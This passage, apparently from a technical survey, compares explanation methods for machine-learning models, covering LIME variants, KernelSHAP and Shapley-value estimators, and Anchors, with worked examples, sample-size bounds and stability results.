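Part of the gain is expected, because any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region, so a method that samples from a smaller region will tend to score better there. The gain in recall is harder to explain this way. For the logistic regression on the Compas data, S-LIME listed all the features the model used, and LIME listed 52% of them. For three time series given to the same network, the best σ was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so a single default is unlikely to suit all of them. The researchers recommend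 choosing σ by R², which peaked at the values where the explanations also covered the important regions best.

Gaudel and colleagues prove that if f is differentiable at the instance, S-LIME's weights tend to its gradient there as σ shrinks. The gradient lists the rates at which the output changes with each feature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* cites a 2021 result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without ranges gives explanations close to those of gradient-based methods. With Gaussian noise of any width, the least-squares slope exactly equals the average gradient over the noise (Stein's lemma). The bandwidth sets how wide a region LIME averages over.

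This also explains why S-LIME helps so little with trees. A tree's output is flat except at its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a model approves anyone earning more than $65,000, and the applicant earns $79,000. With noise of $1,000, practically no copy falls below the cut-off, and the slope is zero. With noise of $20,000, the slope is about 0.016 per $1,000, which reflects the jump and its distance from the applicant. Gaudel and colleagues therefore advise a larger σ for such models, or a rule instead of weights. S-LIME doesn't work for text at all, because a word is either present or absent and can't be changed by a small amount.

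Standard LIME makes large changes to the input, so its weights are less closely related to gradients. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that the weights resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch when the model is sufficiently smooth. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a replacement image to the original, then multiply it by the change in each pixel. For the lender, the formula a(b + c − bc) agrees with the rule on all eight cases, and LIME's weights exactly equal the formula's partial derivatives at the point where a, b and c all equal q. Narrowing the kernel moves that point towards the applicant.

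### Surrogates that can bend

If a straight line fits badly, another option is to use a nonlinear surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues' HF-LIME uses multivariate adaptive regression splines, which join straight segments at points called knots so that a feature's slope can change along its range. It also samples directly from a ball around the instance, a technique taken from LEMON, a 2023 method that keeps the linear surrogate. Comparing LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME separates the effect of the sampling from the effect of the surrogate.

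Shrestha and colleagues tested five tabular datasets, three kinds of model and six bandwidths, measuring the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. On average, LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% below LIME's and 32% below LEMON's. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, which LEMON achieves with a linear surrogate. HF-LIME's nonlinear surrogate helped most with random forests. At a bandwidth of 0.1 on the diabetes data, the forest's error fell from 0.072 with LIME to 0.036 with LEMON and 0.009 with HF-LIME. For a neural network on credit data at the default bandwidth, the errors were 0.650, 0.321 and 0.308. Shrestha and colleagues write that HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout, but their results include exceptions. For a neural network on breast cancer data, for example, HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and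 LEMON's was 0.228.

LIME's error in the same breast cancer test was 0.985. The outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. A least-squares fit with an intercept can't do worse than the best constant on the distribution it was fitted to, so LIME's error suggests a mismatch between the copies it learned from and the 50,000 test points, which came from the ball that LEMON and HF-LIME sample directly. The 32% gain over LEMON is therefore a better estimate of what the non-linear surrogate adds than the gain over LIME.

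HF-LIME's fidelity score also describes the whole spline, but the user gets one number per feature, which combines the coefficients of all the segments involving that feature and omits the positions of the knots. If the method simply adds the coefficients, a feature that affects the spline's output can score zero, because a straight line written as two segments that meet at a knot has coefficients of 1 and −1. A user who wants an explanation with the measured fidelity has to read the spline itself.

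Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed copies. They convert it into an equivalent small neural network, in which each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition, and then adjust all the splits together to reduce LIME's weighted squared error. An ordinary tree chooses its splits one at a time and can't revise them. They report consistently better fidelity than with traditional surrogates on several tabular datasets, though their method takes more computation. They also argue that a reader can still trace a path from the root to a leaf. With gradual splits, though, an input near a boundary gets a blend of several leaves, so one path doesn't account for the whole output.

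For the lender, even an ordinary decision tree would be enough. It would test income first, then the guarantor, then the collateral, and reproduce all eight decisions, including the refusal that the narrower linear fit got wrong. The tree is easy to read because it needs only three tests. A tree that closely follows a complicated model may need far more, and LIME limits an explanation to K features to keep it from growing that long.

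## How many samples the linear fit needs

So far we have computed the lender's weights from all eight cases. In practice, LIME estimates those weights from a random sample, so its estimates differ from run to run.

For the lender, with even odds and no kernel, we can calculate the size of the disagreement. The guarantor's weight is the difference in average output between the roughly n/2 copies that keep the guarantor and the n/2 that lack it, after the fit has accounted for the other two features. The remaining variation is the misfit, the gap between the model and the best linear function, which here has a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimate therefore scatters around its target with a standard deviation of about 0.25 × √(2/n + 2/n), or 0.5/√n. That is 0.05 with 100 copies, 0.025 with 400 and 0.005 with 10,000, so halving the scatter takes four times as many queries.

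If the lender's model were exactly linear in the three features, the misfit would be zero, and any sample with enough different copies would give the same weights. Large disagreements between runs therefore arise partly because a linear function fits the model badly.

Users usually see a short ranked list, which can change even when the weights barely move. The guarantor and the collateral have equal targets, so which one appears in the lender's two-feature explanation is a matter of chance, however large n is. If their targets differed by 0.01 and the scatter stayed the same, it would take about 10,000 copies for the gap to reach two standard deviations.

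Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, ran LIME 100 times to explain a 500-tree random forest's prediction for one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 perturbed samples and reported five features. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists, and their order varied.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

More copies do bring the estimate to its target. Theorem 1 of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives a sample size that is enough for this. If the model's outputs never exceed C in absolute value, the estimated weights and intercept lie within ε of their targets with probability at least 1 − δ whenever n is at least the larger of

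2¹² · C · d⁴ · p⁴ · e^(1/ν²) · log(8d/δ) / (c^(2d) · ε²)

2¹⁵ · C² · d⁷ · p⁸ · e^(2/ν²) · log(8d/δ) / (c^(4d) · ε²)

Here d is the number of features, p is the number of ranges per feature, and c is the same constant as in the formula for the target weights. The error ε is the straight-line distance between the two lists of coefficients, so it combines the errors in all the coefficients.

With 10 features, 4 ranges, the default bandwidth √(0.75d) ≈ 2.74, outputs bounded by 1, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, c is about 0.952. The first expression is then about 2.4 × 10¹³ and the second about 1.5 × 10²⁰. At a million queries per second, the required sample would take nearly five million years. The software's default is 5,000 samples.

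The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it has to cover every bounded model. An ordinary statistical approximation gives a very different figure. For outputs between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the misfit is at most 0.5. If the misfit is spread evenly over the copies, each weight has a standard error of at most about 0.016 with 5,000 copies, and the whole list of weights is typically off by about 0.05. The default sample is then probably large enough for an error of 0.1, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

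The bound is worse for images. Garreau and Mardaoui prove a version that grows with d⁷·e^(4/ν²), and at the image default of ν = 0.25 the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. They acknowledge that it gives poor control when d is large or ν is small. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves convergence for C-LIME, a variant for continuous features, with the same dependence on 1/ε².

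These theorems establish that LIME's estimates converge, and that halving the error takes four times as many samples, while reducing δ takes few extra samples. They justify studying the target in place of the estimate, but they don't give a usable n, so practical methods estimate the sampling error from the sample itself.

### Testing whether the ranking has settled

S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, keeps LIME's sampling and kernel, and increases the number of samples n until a repeat run is unlikely to change the order of the features. A later method by Gaudel and colleagues has the same name but solves a different problem.

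Each time the Lasso adds a feature, it picks the one most strongly correlated with the residual, the part of the output that the fit has not yet explained. Zhou and colleagues compare the two leading candidates, whose estimated correlations are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and accept the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2V/n)

V is the variance of the difference for a single copy, estimated from the sample, and Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is needed because a repeat run would have its own sampling error.

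If the test fails, the method uses its p-value to estimate how many copies to draw next. Suppose 1,000 copies give a p-value of 0.20, or a Z of 0.84. The method then needs about 1,000 × (1.645/0.84)² ≈ 3,800 copies, and starts again with that many. For a tie like the lender's, no sample size is enough, so the user has to set a maximum.

Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. For each model, the table gives averages over 20 runs on one input. The second model is a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 hours, or 600 features in total.

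| Leading features compared | Forest, LIME | Forest, Stabilized-LIME | Sepsis network, LIME | Sepsis network, Stabilized-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| First two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| First three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| First four | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| First five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME used 1,000 copies throughout, while the stabilised version could use up to 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the network. The comparison therefore shows that the stabilised version finds a large enough sample, but not that it uses queries more efficiently.

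The test relies on a normal approximation and treats the earlier steps as fixed. It compares only the top two candidates, because Zhou and colleagues saw no loss from ignoring the rest. The 5% applies to each step, so for a list of five features the chance that a repeat run differs somewhere could be up to 25%. Even when the order is stable, the weights may be inaccurate, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a network of this kind.

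### Putting an interval on each weight

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) reports the uncertainty of the weights. Its method, BayesLIME, treats each output as a linear prediction plus Gaussian noise, with more noise for copies farther from the instance. With the same kernel, its central estimates equal LIME's weights. It also gives each weight a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with a stated probability if the assumptions hold. For one record in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, the intervals overlapped at 100 copies, so it was unclear which feature was most important, but at 2,000 copies one feature clearly was.

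The intervals also yield a forecast of the cost. From a small first batch, the total number of queries needed is about

4s² / (π̄ · (W/z)²)

where s² is the average squared misfit in the batch, π̄ is the average kernel weight, W is the desired precision and z is 1.96 for 95% intervals. The lender has s² = 0.0625 and π̄ = 1, so an interval that extends 0.05 either side of each weight takes about 384 queries. (With only eight distinct cases nobody would do this for the lender, but the arithmetic is the same for larger models.) The paper calls W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the centre to either end. A user who wants the whole interval to be 0.1 wide should enter 0.05.

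The factor of 4 assumes that each feature has an even chance of staying in a copy. For LIME on tabular data, a feature stays in its range a quarter of the time, so the factor is 16/3, which means a third more queries. The noise assumption is more doubtful because a deterministic model departs from a straight line in the same way each time. This systematic misfit may be concentrated in certain copies, which can make the intervals too narrow or too wide.

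Bootstrapping avoids the noise assumption. It resamples the stored copies and their outputs with replacement and refits the surrogate each time, which requires no further queries. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, did this for image and text classifiers and measured how closely the refitted surrogates agreed on the ranking. Agreement rose with the number of copies used to fit each surrogate, while fitting more surrogates only made the estimate of agreement more reliable. They also kept the copies fixed and drew each output from a randomly chosen member of an ensemble of five networks. The surrogate's weights still varied, so some uncertainty can come from the model and remain however many copies the explainer draws.

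### Using prior knowledge

When a model is slow, a large sample may take too long to collect. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained why an image network labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". They could make only about 100 queries within a 20-second limit, and three runs gave noticeably different explanations.

BayLIME, not to be confused with BayesLIME, adds information from outside the sample, such as explanations of similar inputs or the output of another explanation method. For a single feature with constant kernel weight w, its estimate is

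λ/(λ + αwn) · prior weight + αwn/(λ + αwn) · sample weight

The prior carries as much weight as λ samples, and αwn is the effective size of the real sample. Since the prior doesn't depend on the random draws, it reduces the variation between runs.

The prior also pulls the estimates towards its own values. Suppose it gives the lender's guarantor a weight of zero and counts for as much as a sample of 100 copies. By this formula, the scatter halves from 0.05 to 0.025, but the estimates centre on 0.125 when the target is 0.25. A strong enough prior would give nearly identical explanations in every run, whatever the model did, so repeatability alone can't show whether the prior helped. Zhao and colleagues report better fidelity as well as consistency, but that depends on the quality of the prior.

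### Drawing the copies from the kernel

A narrow kernel wastes most of LIME's queries because nearly all the copies get negligible weight. *GLIME* avoids this by building the kernel into the sampling. For images, its GLIME-Binomial version keeps each patch with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ² = 2ν², as in the lender's bandwidth example. Its target therefore matches LIME's, apart from a rescaling of the ridge penalty.

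For an image with 20 patches and σ = 0.5, LIME removes about half the patches from a typical copy, giving it a weight of e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Kernel sampling keeps each patch with probability 0.982, so about 30% of the copies lack at least one patch, and every copy has full weight.

In experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.25, two runs of LIME shared on average about 11 of their 20 most important patches (a Jaccard index of about 0.4), even with over 2,000 copies. GLIME-Binomial gave stable lists with 200 to 400 copies. With 2,048 copies, LIME's R² was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and 0.5.

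The result at σ = 0.25 is less impressive than it looks. By the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial removes each patch with a probability of about 10⁻⁷ at this setting. If the experiment followed the formula, all 400 copies of a 20-patch image were almost certainly unaltered. A fit to identical inputs gives the same weights every time, but those weights contain no information about the patches. The comparison at σ = 0.5 avoids this problem.

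The paper describes σ = 0.25 as LIME's default for images, but the paper's kernel measures distance by the number of removed patches. The LIME software's default kernel, which uses cosine distance, is much wider, so sampling from it would save far fewer samples.

The paper also claims that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. In its theorems, the sufficient sample size grows as d⁹·2^(8d)·e^(8/σ²) for LIME and as d⁵·e^(4/σ²) for GLIME-Binomial. But both are upper bounds, so the larger one doesn't prove that LIME needs that many samples. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for the fit without a ridge penalty has no 2^(8d) factor. The experiments are better evidence than the theorems that GLIME-Binomial has an advantage with narrow kernels.

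### Choosing which copies to query

All the methods so far except one draw their copies at random. The exception is BayesLIME's optional focused sampling, which favours copies whose outputs the surrogate is least certain about and made explanations up to twice as fast in Slack and colleagues' tests. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, develop this idea into a method called EAGLE. From a pool of 1,000 candidates it repeatedly queries the ten with the highest score

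π(z) · zᵀVz

The matrix V describes how uncertain the weights still are in each direction, so zᵀVz is large when querying the copy z would narrow down a poorly known combination of weights. The kernel π(z) favours copies close to the instance. V depends on which copies EAGLE has already queried but not on the model's outputs for them, so EAGLE spreads its queries efficiently but does not adapt them to those outputs.

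Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for an error of at most ε is of order (d + log(1/δ))/(κε²), which they describe as linear in the number of features, d. κ measures how evenly the queries cover all directions. Because the proof limits each code to length 1, κ can't exceed 1/d, so the bound grows at least with d². It is still far smaller than the bound for tabular LIME. With ten features, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, the best possible κ, noise of 0.5 and true weights of total length 1, Chugh and colleagues' bound is about 13,000 queries on the scaled codes.

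Much of the improvement comes from assuming that the model is linear plus random noise, in which case every choice of copies leads to the same weights. If the model is non-linear, choosing the copies changes the distribution used for the fit, and therefore the weights that the fit converges to. A rule that selects some copies more often can then converge quickly to different weights from LIME's.

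The researchers compared the top five features across repeated runs on 50 inputs per dataset, with EAGLE limited to 500 queries. The figures are average Jaccard indices.

| | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult Income | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayLIME | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
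| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |

EAGLE was more stable than LIME on all six datasets. GLIME was less stable than LIME on five of them, which suggests that its advantage doesn't hold for every kernel and kind of data. BayLIME and BayesLIME differed little from LIME.

EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reach the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500. D-efficiency measures how far the uncertainty in the weights has shrunk, which is close to what EAGLE's score maximises, so some advantage was expected. On a separate measure of whether signs and rankings agreed between runs, EAGLE needed 52% to 88% fewer queries.

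Choosing which samples to query also takes time. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 queries took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE and 0.11 seconds with LIME. If LIME's running time kept growing with the number of queries at the measured rate, LIME could have made about 40,000 queries in 8.2 seconds. Careful selection is worthwhile when the model is slow or the supplier charges for each query, but it wastes time on a small random forest.

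### A stable explanation that fits badly

Knab, Marton and colleagues' survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) puts stability and fidelity in separate categories of problem, and a small example shows why. A bank's fraud model adds 0.8 to a payment's score if either the card or the customer's phone is abroad, but not both. It also adds 0.1 if the payment happens at night. The payment to be explained took place at night, with the card abroad and the phone at home, so it scored 0.9.

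Each perturbation changes each of the three features with probability 1/2. The effects of the card and the phone cancel out on average, as in the earlier model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds. The target weights are therefore 0 for both the card and the phone, and 0.1 for the time of day.

With 5,000 copies, each weight has a standard error of about 0.011. The time of day ranks first in almost every run, and its weight has a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.12. It would also pass the ranking test for first place. But the fit has an R² of only about 0.015, and it misses the mismatch that accounts for 0.8 of the 0.9.

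Drawing more copies would only narrow the interval around 0.1. Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty of the weights goes to zero, while the error term approaches the surrogate's own misfit. BayesLIME therefore reports the two separately. In the fraud example, the typical misfit stays at 0.4, so a user who checked it would see that the surrogate fits poorly.

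### When each query is expensive

Every query to a large language model with a long prompt takes time and money, and the prompt may contain hundreds of sentences. A plain least-squares fit needs at least one more query than there are features, but far fewer can be enough if only a few features matter. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose 5 sentences out of 1,000, and in principle 43 yes-or-no answers can identify which 5 were chosen. When few features matter, and under suitable conditions on the copies, the number of queries the Lasso needs grows roughly with the number of relevant features times the logarithm of the total number of features.

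ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah, Georgiev and Madry, 2024) applies the idea to how a language model uses its context, the documents supplied with a question. It deletes sentences from the context at random and measures how probable the model's original response remains. It then fits a Lasso to these probabilities on the log-odds scale, and the weights indicate which sentences the response depended on. The researchers tested it with 32 to 256 deletions per response.

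ContextCite's surrogate is linear, so it would miss two sentences that matter only together, just as LIME misses the card and the phone. Adding a term for every pair would fix this, but 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs. SPEX, a 2025 method by Kang, Butler and colleagues, assumes that only a few interactions matter and finds them with a sparse Fourier transform, using techniques from error-correcting codes. It can handle about 1,000 features but needs tens of thousands of queries.

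ProxySPEX, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues published later that year, needs about a tenth as many. It fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the important interactions from the trees. This reduction relies on a pattern the researchers often found in language models: when several features interact, smaller groups of them usually have effects too. The fraud model doesn't follow this pattern, because the card and the phone have no effect on average except as a pair. Splitting on either one first doesn't improve a tree's fit, so among hundreds of features the tree could easily miss both.

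## Weighting the fit so that it returns Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on a bandwidth the user must choose. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's squared error but derived the weighting kernel from properties that a division of a prediction among features should have. They proved that only Shapley values have all of these properties and found the kernel that makes the fit return those values. They called the method KernelSHAP.

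KernelSHAP compares the instance with a *baseline*, which supplies the values of the features that a copy doesn't keep. With d features, a copy that keeps s of them gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, so the fit has to be exact in those two cases. This gives two constraints: the intercept equals the model's output for the baseline, and the intercept plus all the weights equals its output for the instance. There is no penalty on complexity.

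This kernel is not local, because it gives a copy that keeps only one feature the same weight as a copy that loses only one. With ten features, both get 0.1, while a copy that keeps five gets 0.0014. These extremes are informative because a copy with one feature kept shows what that feature does alone, and a copy with one feature removed shows what it adds when all the others are present.

### The lender's Shapley values

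We can take as the baseline an applicant with no stable income, guarantor or collateral, whom the lender refuses. The intercept is then 0, and the three weights φa, φb and φc must sum to 1. The other six cases keep one or two features, and each gets a weight of 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3. The weighted squared error is

1/3 · [φa² + φb² + φc² + (φa + φb − 1)² + (φa + φc − 1)² + (φb + φc)²]

The guarantor and the collateral play the same role in the model, so each has weight (1 − φa)/2. The expression then simplifies to 1/3 · [φa² + 2(1 − φa)²], which is smallest at φa = 2/3. Income therefore gets 2/3, and the guarantor and the collateral get 1/6 each.

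Computing the Shapley values from their definition gives the same numbers. This means adding the three features to the baseline in every possible order and recording which one turns the refusal into an approval each time.

| Order of adding features | Feature that secures approval |
|---|---|
| Income, guarantor, collateral | Guarantor |
| Income, collateral, guarantor | Collateral |
| Guarantor, income, collateral | Income |
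| Guarantor, collateral, income | Income |
| Collateral, income, guarantor | Income |
| Collateral, guarantor, income | Income |

Income secures approval in four of the six orders, and each of the others does so in one.

LIME's weights with even odds and no kernel were 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Both fits weight the six middle cases equally, so the two constraints account for the whole difference. In the lender's formula, ab + ac − abc, Shapley values divide each product equally among its features, so income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. LIME also gives each feature in a pair 1/2, but it gives each feature in the triple only 1/4. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, reports that replacing LIME's kernel with the Shapley kernel significantly changes how the fit divides non-linear effects among features.

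The two methods are also related through the bandwidth. When LIME's copies keep each feature with probability q, the lender's weights are 1 − (1 − q)² for income and q(1 − q) for each of the others. Averaged over all values of q from 0 to 1, these weights equal the Shapley values, 2/3 and 1/6. The same holds for any model if the copies take their missing values from the baseline and LIME's linear fit includes every feature. A Shapley value is therefore an average of LIME weights over neighbourhoods of every width, including those where the copies keep almost none of the instance's feature values.

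### What the axioms guarantee

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, list the four classical axioms that only Shapley values satisfy together. Efficiency requires the values to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the instance and the baseline. Symmetry requires equal values for two features that always have the same effect. The null-player axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that never changes the output. Additivity requires the explanation of a sum of models to equal the sum of their explanations. LIME's even-odds weights satisfy every axiom except efficiency. For the lender, they sum to 1.25, while the output changes by 1.

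Lundberg and Lee derive the same values from a different set of properties. One is consistency, which requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset as before.

None of these axioms requires the surrogate to fit well. Over the lender's six middle cases, the typical gap between the surrogate and the model is 1/3. Like the narrower of LIME's two fits, the surrogate would wrongly approve an applicant with only a stable income, whom it scores at 0.67. Efficiency still holds exactly, because it concerns only the two end cases.

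The sign of a value can mislead too. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Both values are positive, yet curing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5. The surrogate also predicts a score of 1 for a fever alone, when the model's output is 5. The values correctly divide the total of 2, but they do not define a region in which the surrogate predicts the model's output.

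### Shapley values as a measure of importance

These values depend on the baseline, which is one objection to reading them as importance. In the earlier fraud example, changing every feature of the suspicious payment gives a daytime payment with the card at home and the phone abroad, which scores 0.8. Against that baseline, the card and the phone both get zero and the time of day gets 0.1, as with LIME. If the bank instead chooses a daytime payment with both at home, which scores 0, the card gets 0.8, the time of day still gets 0.1, and the phone gets zero because it is at home in both payments. The second explanation is far more useful to a fraud analyst, but both satisfy the axioms equally well.

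The explainer must also decide how to fill in missing features when there is no single baseline. Suppose a lender's model approves exactly the applicants who own a home. In the earlier data, 60% own one, and everyone with a mortgage does. For an applicant with both, drawing the missing features independently gives home ownership a value of 0.4 and the mortgage zero. Averaging the model's output over real applicants who share the kept features instead gives each feature 0.2, because having a mortgage implies owning a home.

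The mortgage gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. This doesn't break the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the averaged outputs and not to the model itself. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the second approach but usually approximate them by the first. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent.

They reply that users should report such choices with the result, just as LIME's users should report D. The purpose of the explanation can also determine the choice, as it did for the rule about mortgages.

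Another objection is that people interpret the values as causal effects. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. For example, a value of 0.2 for the mortgage is no reason to expect that taking out a mortgage would help the next applicant.

Different attribution methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between these explanations was below 0.5. In their view, asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Under the uniqueness theorem, anyone who accepts the axioms, the baseline and the treatment of missing features must accept the resulting Shapley values, but the theorem doesn't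 show that these values measure what a particular reader means by importance.

Lundberg and Lee offer some evidence that people find the division natural. They asked 30 people to divide the sickness score between the symptoms, and 52 people to divide among three men a prize that depended only on the highest of their scores. The most common answers were much closer to Shapley values than to the results of the other methods tested, including LIME. But the participants already knew how the outputs arose, so the study tested their ideas of fair credit, not whether they could use the values to predict a model's output.

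### Estimating the values from a sample

An exact fit needs the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets. KernelSHAP draws subsets with probability proportional to the kernel and fits the linear model to them with equal weights, keeping the two constraints. Every query helps estimate every feature's value, so the method is more efficient than sampling feature orders separately for each feature.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) makes KernelSHAP faster by pairing each sampled subset with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the subset drops. Across four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy, averaging about 9 times. The paper also derives an unbiased version, whose estimates are correct on average, but without pairing it needed at least 90 times as many samples as paired KernelSHAP. The original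 method's bias was negligible, so removing it did not justify the extra variance.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing works. Any model output is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values because a feature's contribution to it changes sign when the order of adding features is reversed, so the contributions from the two orders cancel. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing makes the regression fit the two parts separately, so the even part no longer adds noise to the estimates.

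The fraud model's mismatch between card and phone is even when the baseline changes every feature, which is why both got zero there.

*Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, proves that pairing also helps the original KernelSHAP in large samples. Pairing does not necessarily help other estimators. *Adalina* (2026) derives the exact condition under which pairing lowers the error of its own method.

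### Deciding when to stop

Covert and Lee also suggest stopping the sampling when the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates, for example t = 0.01. For the original KernelSHAP, they estimate the standard deviation from several small independent runs and assume that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as it was in their experiments.

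For the lender, the gap is 2/3 − 1/6 = 0.5, so the standard deviation must fall to 0.005. With n samples, income's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.62/√n without pairing and 0.33/√n with it. The rule therefore needs about 15,600 queries without pairing and 4,400 with it. (Querying the six middle cases once each would give the exact answer, but larger models don't allow this.)

### Guarantees on the number of queries

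Musco and Witter changed the sampling probabilities to follow *leverage scores*, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the fit. Sampling by these scores has well-understood guarantees. Computing them for 2ᵈ rows would normally be impractical, but Musco and Witter prove that the row for a subset of size s has a score of 1/C(d, s). Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then a random subset of that size. With 50 features, about 23% of KernelSHAP's samples keep or drop just one feature, compared with about 4% under leverage sampling.

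For Leverage SHAP, a number of queries of order

d · log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

is enough to bring the weighted squared error within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The squared distance between the estimated and exact lists of values is then at most

ε · γ · (sum of the squared Shapley values)

where γ is the squared misfit of the best linear function divided by the squared size of its fitted part, after both have been adjusted for the constraint on the sum. For the lender, γ is 2 and the squared values sum to 1/2, so the squared distance is at most ε. A total error of 0.05 therefore requires ε = 0.0025.

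The number of queries grows almost in proportion to the number of features, which is a great improvement on the bounds for LIME. But this number is known only up to a constant, so a user can't work out from it how many queries to make. A smaller δ also requires many more queries here, since cutting it from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the second term five times as large. The first bound compares the estimate with the best possible linear fit, which may itself be poor, so it doesn't guarantee a good fit.

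Musco and Witter tested the method on tree models, whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. The table gives the median squared error relative to the sum of the squared values, with ten queries per feature. The optimised version of KernelSHAP uses pairing and avoids repeated subsets.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0237 | 0.0037 | 0.0010 |
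| Adult | 0.0412 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

Averaged over eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the error of the optimised version. Pairing had a larger effect, cutting Leverage SHAP's own error by a factor of about four or more. The tested software also fixes the exact number of queries. The proof doesn't cover this change, but Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold.

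In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) later proved finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP itself. Before that, users could rely only on its convergence in the limit and on experiments.

The error bound grows with the misfit, so a better-fitting surrogate can also reduce the error. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to the regression, then divides each product's coefficient equally among the features in it. With unlimited samples, this still returns the exact Shapley values. The query bound has the same form, but with the number of terms in place of the number of features. The time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms.

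Fumagalli and colleagues reduce this burden by fitting only odd terms. Their method, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX's boosted trees to find the important interactions, then runs the regression on those. With about 100 queries per feature, it had the best average rank among 11 estimators across eight problems. On a crime dataset with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for Leverage SHAP. RegressionMSR, which combines trees with a correction for their errors, was more accurate on two of the smaller problems, a text classifier and an image classifier.

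## Searching for a rule with high coverage at a required precision

A rule applies only to inputs that meet its conditions, whereas LIME's weights and Shapley values don't specify which inputs an explanation applies to. Among the rules that hold for the instance being explained, Anchors looks for the one with the highest coverage, subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability in this constraint is over the search's random sampling. If each feature has an even chance of being removed, the lender's rule "stable income" has precision 0.75 whichever copies the search draws. But a different draw might lead the search to return a different rule. The constraint means that the returned rule may fall short of τ in at most a fraction δ of runs.

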